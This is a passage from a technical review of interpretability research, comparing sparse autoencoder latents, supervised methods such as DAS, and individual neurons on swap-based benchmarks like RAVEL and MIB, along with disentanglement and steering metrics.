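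In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the same check to the toy network's third neuron, which actually carries the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the check.

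The same arithmetic for the suspicious direction gives 2.6, which is better than the result for the genuine one. Scaling the remaining part to length one first gives 5 for both directions. Either way, the check doesn't distinguish between them in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions. They base their argument on the experiments with GPT-2.

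Wu and colleagues find those unconvincing as well. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the preference halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, which many directions could do. Wu and colleagues insist on training with many examples and testing on others.

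Testing on new examples doesn't settle the matter, though. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", and add one neuron to it. The neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. Along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb, a swap from "man" to "woman" would change "is" to "are", as if the verb agreed with gender. The swap would also work for nouns outside the training set, because the neuron records their gender too. Unlike the dormant neuron in the toy network, the direction that controls the verb is in normal use, and the false feature combines two different concepts. In experiments on agreement and two-digit addition, Sutter and colleagues used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found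 such "parasite features" in pretrained models.

A parasite on RAVEL could connect an unused copy of a city's country to the directions that determine the answer. Iso wouldn't detect it, because the language would stay the same. But such a parasite should be harder to build for country than for gender, because 158 countries would require many directions to line up, while joining two directions is enough for the two gender values in these sentences.

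Makelov and colleagues' example is one case of a broader problem, that swaps create hidden vectors no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens even when the coordinates are plain neurons. If the natural vectors fill a circle of radius $r$, taking one coordinate from each of two points can give a point at a distance of $r\sqrt2$ from the center. In experiments, a variant of DAS, SAE reconstructions and edits along an average difference all moved vectors away from their natural distribution. Grant and colleagues consider this harmless if later layers ignore the change and harmful if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They reduced the shift in a 7-billion-parameter model, without lowering accuracy, by adding a loss term that keeps altered vectors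 closer to natural ones. None of the RAVEL-style scores for SAEs or DAS includes this correction, so the concern applies to both methods.

### Unequal supervision

DAS learns its directions from labeled swaps, whereas an SAE is trained without labels, which are used only afterward, when a mask selects among its latents. If DAS scores higher than the SAE, the SAE's latents may be badly aligned with the attribute, or DAS may simply benefit from being trained on the test's own objective.

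The shared task shows how much the gap between SAEs and a supervised method can depend on the supervised method. On Llama 3.1, SAE latents trailed DAS by 11, 8 and 8 points for continent, country and language, and trailed the orthogonal variant by 20, 20 and 17. The SAEs are the same in both comparisons, so the larger gap reflects progress in supervised training and can't count against them. No fixed gap to a supervised method can therefore show that an SAE has failed.

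If the supervised scores are genuine, the gap shows that the hidden vectors allow a much better linear split than any selection of latents achieved. The best evidence that they are genuine comes from the original RAVEL tests on new entities. MDAS transferred the country in 65.6% of cases for cities absent from its training data, and a memorized table of cities would have had no entries for them. The longitude results are stronger evidence, because a linear probe predicted longitude for only 13% of unseen cities, while an MDAS swap transferred it in 46.0% of cases. The probes used an earlier layer, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a featurizer that had to identify the longitude before writing it in should also have done poorly. One that copies whatever the source vector holds would not have that problem. Testing on new prompts similarly guards against features that fit only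 certain wordings.

Held-out data gives weaker protection against parasite features, as the gender neuron shows, and no protection when the tests don't hold out entities, as in Chaudhary and Geiger's experiment on GPT-2 small. A useful control would assign each city a random country and train DAS to produce that country after a swap. If DAS succeeded on the cities it was trained on, its score on those cities with their real countries would be weak evidence about the model.

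The comparison with neurons avoids most of these difficulties. Mueller and colleagues trained masks over neurons and over latents on the same swaps with the same labels, and neither mask could alter a direction. In the toy network, a mask over neurons can't exploit the dormant pathway, because the output remains 1 whether the mask copies the first neuron, the second or both. Only a method that can combine the two neurons can build the false feature. Latents are also fixed in advance, so a mask over them is far less able than DAS to construct a pathway of its own.

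Neurons also need no extra training, because they are already part of the model, while an SAE must be trained on millions or billions of tokens. If that training separates attributes, a mask over the SAE's latents should score higher than a mask over neurons. On Llama 3.1 it scored lower, by 4, 3 and 3 points on average. This result doesn't depend on how well better supervised methods perform or on whether DAS has found something real.

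The comparison with neurons isn't perfectly even, since there are more latents than neurons and only the SAE has a reconstruction error. It also can't fully replace the supervised reference, because if latents and neurons both score low, we can't tell whether the attributes are separable at all. For cities, DAS and its successors show that they are separable.

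## Tests with several concepts at once, and a second look at neurons (2025–2026)

Facts about cities are awkward for testing separation because some of them, such as country and continent, depend on one another. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this by testing SAEs on sentence properties that can occur in any combination. Aaron Mueller was also the first author of MIB, which is a separate study.

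### Four concepts in every sentence

The researchers wrote a grammar that generates English sentences and labels each one with four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The concepts have 11 possible values in total, and no value of one concept entails a value of another.

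The grammar also let them control how often two values occur together. In the main experiment, they selected training sentences so that the correlation between positive sentiment and science ranged from 0 to 1. At a correlation of 1, every positive sentence is about science and every science sentence is positive, so nothing in the training data distinguishes the two. They trained SAEs on hidden vectors from these sentences, then tested them on 1,007 sentences in which the two values were uncorrelated. An SAE that had merged the two values into one latent would do badly on a negative sentence about science. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, stayed the same throughout.

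Mueller, Lee and colleagues trained standard ReLU SAEs, top-k SAEs and two less common designs, SpADE and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE). SpADE makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in the hidden space, and the SSAE learns from the difference between two sentences' hidden vectors. They compared these with public SAEs, an untrained SAE and residual-stream neurons, and used linear probes trained on the labels as the supervised reference.

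They first measured how well a single coordinate tracks each value. For past tense, they picked the latent whose activation correlated most with past tense on the training sentences, then calculated its correlation on the test sentences. Averaged over all concepts, probes did much better than any SAE. Most methods, including the probes, got worse once the training correlation rose above 0.5.

Another pair of measures starts from a classifier that predicts the concepts from all the latents. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of latent $i$'s importance to the classifier that comes from predicting concept $j$. The disentanglement of the latent is

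$$D_i = 1 - H(P_{i1},\dots,P_{i4}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, scaled so that its maximum is 1. $D_i$ is 1 if the latent helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all four. Completeness uses the same formula in the other direction, so it is 1 if a single latent does all the predicting for a concept.

Every SAE design scored high on disentanglement, meaning that most latents were informative about one concept, and low on completeness, meaning that each concept was spread over many latents. When the researchers limited the number of latents a probe could use, its performance improved little beyond about ten. In Gemma, small sets of latents from the top-k SAE and the SSAE predicted the concepts better than equally small sets of neurons, but latents from the ReLU SAE did not.

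### Steering one concept and measuring the rest

High disentanglement suggests that amplifying a latent for past tense should not change sentiment. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this by choosing one latent for each value, based on its estimated effect on the model's final layer. They set the latent to five times its highest activation on the training data, added the reconstruction error back and continued the run. They then used probes on the final layer to measure how the probability of each value had changed.

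Let $\Delta_i(j)$ be the change in the log probability of value $j$ when the researchers steer with the latent for value $i$. They defined two ratios:

$$\mathrm{Selectivity}(i) = \frac{|\Delta_i(i)|}{\sum_j |\Delta_i(j)|}, \qquad \mathrm{Independence}(i) = \frac{|\Delta_i(i)|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j(i)|}.$$

Both sums include only the values of other concepts, because making a sentence more positive should also make it less negative. Selectivity is low if the latent for past tense also changes other concepts, and independence is low if latents for other concepts change past tense. Neither ratio has an upper limit. A latent that changed every value equally would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14, since there are seven to nine values outside each concept.

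The table gives the mean, with the best single case in parentheses. The number after each SAE's name is the correlation in its training data.

| Model and measure | ReLU, 0.1 | ReLU, 0.9 | Top-k, 0.1 | Top-k, 0.9 | SSAE, 0.1 | SSAE, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, independence | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.36 (1.00) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.42 (1.41) |
| Pythia, selectivity | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.62 (2.74) |
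| Gemma, independence | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.33 (0.76) | 0.22 (0.29) | 0.21 (0.51) |
| Gemma, selectivity | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.25 (0.98) |

At a selectivity of 0.25, the changes to other concepts add up to four times the change to the target. These changes are spread over seven to nine values, so each value changes about half as much as the target on average. A few latents are much more selective, but most change many concepts they are not supposed to affect.

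Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the cause. Nine of the twelve mean scores are at least as high at a correlation of 0.9 as at 0.1, and the other three scores are at most 0.05 lower. The model's own representation is also an unlikely cause. Linear probes identified each concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the other three concepts, so the concepts are separable in the hidden vectors.

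The researchers also steered with two latents at once and found that the combined effect almost exactly equaled the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00). They conclude that the latents act on separate subspaces. This is a weaker inference than it looks. Suppose that the layers after the edit were linear and that the probe measured the direction $w$. Adding $a\,d_1$ and $b\,d_2$ to the hidden vector would change the probe's output by

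$$w\cdot(a\,d_1 + b\,d_2) = a\,(w\cdot d_1) + b\,(w\cdot d_2),$$

which is the sum of the separate effects even if $d_1$ and $d_2$ are nearly parallel. The result may only show that the later layers respond to these edits almost linearly.

The procedure is harsher than a RAVEL swap. A swap gives each latent a value it has on a real prompt, whereas five times the maximum is far outside the normal range, which may cause some of the interference. A RAVEL mask can also combine hundreds of latents, while each steering test here used one latent for a concept spread over ten or more. The evidence comes from probes on the last layer, not from the model's answers. Most importantly for the comparison with neurons, the researchers steered only with SAE latents. Their results show that a latent can look specific to one concept and still change several, but not whether a neuron would change fewer.

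### A separability score that favors latents

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared latents with neurons in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, and the latents performed much better. They use "neuron" to mean one entry of a hidden vector, as the RAVEL-style benchmarks do. They tested Gemma 2 2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model with public SAEs on five datasets that label words or texts with concepts such as parts of speech, news topics and emotions.

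Their score asks how differently a unit (a neuron or a latent) behaves from one concept to the next. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of the unit's activation on inputs with concept $i$, out of $k$ concepts, and let $M$ be the average of these distributions. The score is a normalized Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$D_{\text{JS}} = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac1k\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

It is 0 if the activations have the same distribution for every concept, and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Averaging over all the units in a layer gives these results for Gemma:

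| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

One scoring rule probably inflates the gap. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to a single concept. A rarely active latent can easily meet this condition, but a neuron hardly ever does, because its activation is almost never exactly zero. For example, suppose a latent is active on 2% of sports articles and on no business articles. If zeros count as activations, the two distributions are nearly the same and the formula gives about 0.10, but under the special rule the latent scores 1. A wider dictionary tends to have more of these rare latents, which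 may partly explain why the larger SAE scores higher.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) points out another limitation of the score, which is that it requires concept labels. A latent can therefore score as specific to a label when it actually stands for something narrower. For example, a latent that is active only on the word "Paris" would get a perfect score for continent, country and language, but it could not be used to separate them in a swap test.

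Neurons have the opposite problem with this kind of measure. If each of 200 neurons carries a little information about a city's country along with much else, each neuron's distributions for France and Japan will overlap heavily, and it will score low. Yet swapping all 200 might reliably change the country. A mask is scored on the combined effect of its coordinates, and the other information they carry matters only if it affects the other answers.

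But differences in what is measured can't explain everything, because Fereidouni and colleagues also intervened on the model. They tried to erase one concept, such as a news topic, while keeping the model accurate on the others. Their score was the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. Latents scored higher than neurons in all 40 comparisons using AURA, an earlier method that dampens each unit according to how well its activation identifies the concept. Using their own method, latents scored higher in 38 of 40.

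That method scales down an activation $x$ by the probability that it came from the target concept $c$, assuming that all concepts are equally common:

$$\tilde x = \left(1 - \frac{f_c(x)}{\sum_m f_m(x)}\right)x.$$

If an activation is three times as likely on sports articles as on each of three other topics, the probability is 3/6 and the method halves the activation. It does not change activations that are more than 2.5 standard deviations from their average for the target concept.

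Erasure suits latents better than neurons. A latent is zero on most inputs, so zero is an ordinary value for it and usually means the concept is absent. A neuron's typical value may be far from zero, so pushing it toward zero can produce a vector unlike any the model normally computes. A swap avoids this difference because it gives both latents and neurons values from a real prompt.

The method closest to a RAVEL mask was full masking, which sets every selected unit to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With full masking, latents were better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Their advantage appeared when the intervention could treat different activations of the same unit differently, or dampen each unit by a different amount. A binary mask can do neither, so swap tests may miss some of this advantage.

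### RAVEL scores for newer autoencoders

If splitting and absorption were the main obstacles in swap tests, SAEs that suffer less from them should score higher on RAVEL. *C²R* (2026) adds a term to the training objective of BatchTopK SAEs that reduces both problems more than a competing method that pushes latents' directions apart, but leaves the RAVEL score about the same. This is evidence against absorption as the main obstacle, though it isn't decisive. If the absorption score came from spelling, as it does in SAEBench, the new term may have reduced absorption for letters but not for countries and continents.

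BeFOND is the clearest improvement so far, with a score of 0.827 on Gemma 2 2B. Vafaii and colleagues prove that an ordinary encoder has a limit that more training can't remove. In their model of the data, if one latent's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a fixed projection of the hidden vector always gives the right probability that the latent's concept is present. BeFOND avoids this limit through repeated adjustment.

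BeFOND's training rule may matter as much for cities. In ordinary training, a direction for a rare concept improves slowly because the concept seldom appears. BeFOND's rule gives rare and common concepts the same local learning rate. Most countries are rarely mentioned in general text, and an SAE that has poorly learned the direction for Kyrgyzstan can't transfer it in a swap. But Vafaii and colleagues used synthetic data to test the rule's effect on rare concepts, so its contribution to the RAVEL score is still unknown.

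There is still no neuron score to compare with BeFOND's. In MIB, neurons scored 1 to 4 points higher than SAE latents on cities, on average, while in SAEBench BeFOND scored about 8 points higher than BatchTopK. The two benchmarks use different test pairs, but a gain of that size in MIB would put latents ahead of neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues tested frozen encoders as well as frozen decoders. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 160 and its encoder frozen at random starting values scored 0.63 on RAVEL, about 0.1 below the fully trained SAEs. So the score depends on both the encoder's training and the decoder's directions.

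### The 2026 case for MLP neurons

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed. This doesn't directly explain why neurons do so well in swap tests, because these researchers study the hidden units inside MLP layers, while the benchmarks swap entries of the residual stream.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining irregularities to neurons that come to detect related patterns during training. One neuron began by detecting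 "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

Tigges and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP units on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A judge model given a description of a neuron could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

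In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In their second post, they report that steering a model with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods.

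*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the sparsity claim. It measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which is still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had to keep. The number needed per token rose about twentyfold, because the larger models have many more neurons.

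Even if the optimists are right about MLP neurons, their findings say little about single entries of the residual stream. Suppose that someone rotates the residual stream by a matrix $R$, so that each hidden vector $h$ becomes $Rh$, and adjusts every weight matrix that writes to it or reads from it. An MLP layer that used to compute $W_{\text{in}}h$ now computes

$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(Rh) = W_{\text{in}}h.$$

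Apart from details of the normalization layers, every MLP unit has the same activation as before and the model gives the same answers, but each entry of the residual stream is now a mixture of all the old ones. A model could therefore have interpretable MLP neurons and uninterpretable residual-stream entries. Mixing the MLP units in the same way would generally change the model's answers, because a non-linear function acts on each unit separately.

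Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this difference between the residual stream and the MLP neurons. Linsefors thinks the residual stream holds overlapping directions because it needs compression much more, while overlap in the MLP neurons too would cause too much interference. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but if it is correct, residual-stream entries are the less promising place to look for single concepts.

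The evidence on MLP neurons also does not cover the separation that RAVEL tests. Shone and Dunlap counted cases in which a neuron adds two *unrelated* concepts. Their count would exclude a neuron that adds both "France" and "French" whenever the text mentions Paris, and Cammarata would probably say that this neuron has one main job. Swapping it would still change the country and the language together. Making a model get a fact wrong also usually takes changes to many neurons, so a fair test of MLP neurons would need a mask over units in many layers.

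So the neuron scores in MIB still need an explanation. Residual-stream entries may line up with attributes better than chance, or any set of perpendicular axes might do as well, since a mask over such axes has few values to learn and no reconstruction error. Researchers could test this by applying one random rotation to all the hidden vectors and training the same mask on the rotated entries. If the scores stayed the same, they would not depend on any special alignment between neurons and attributes.
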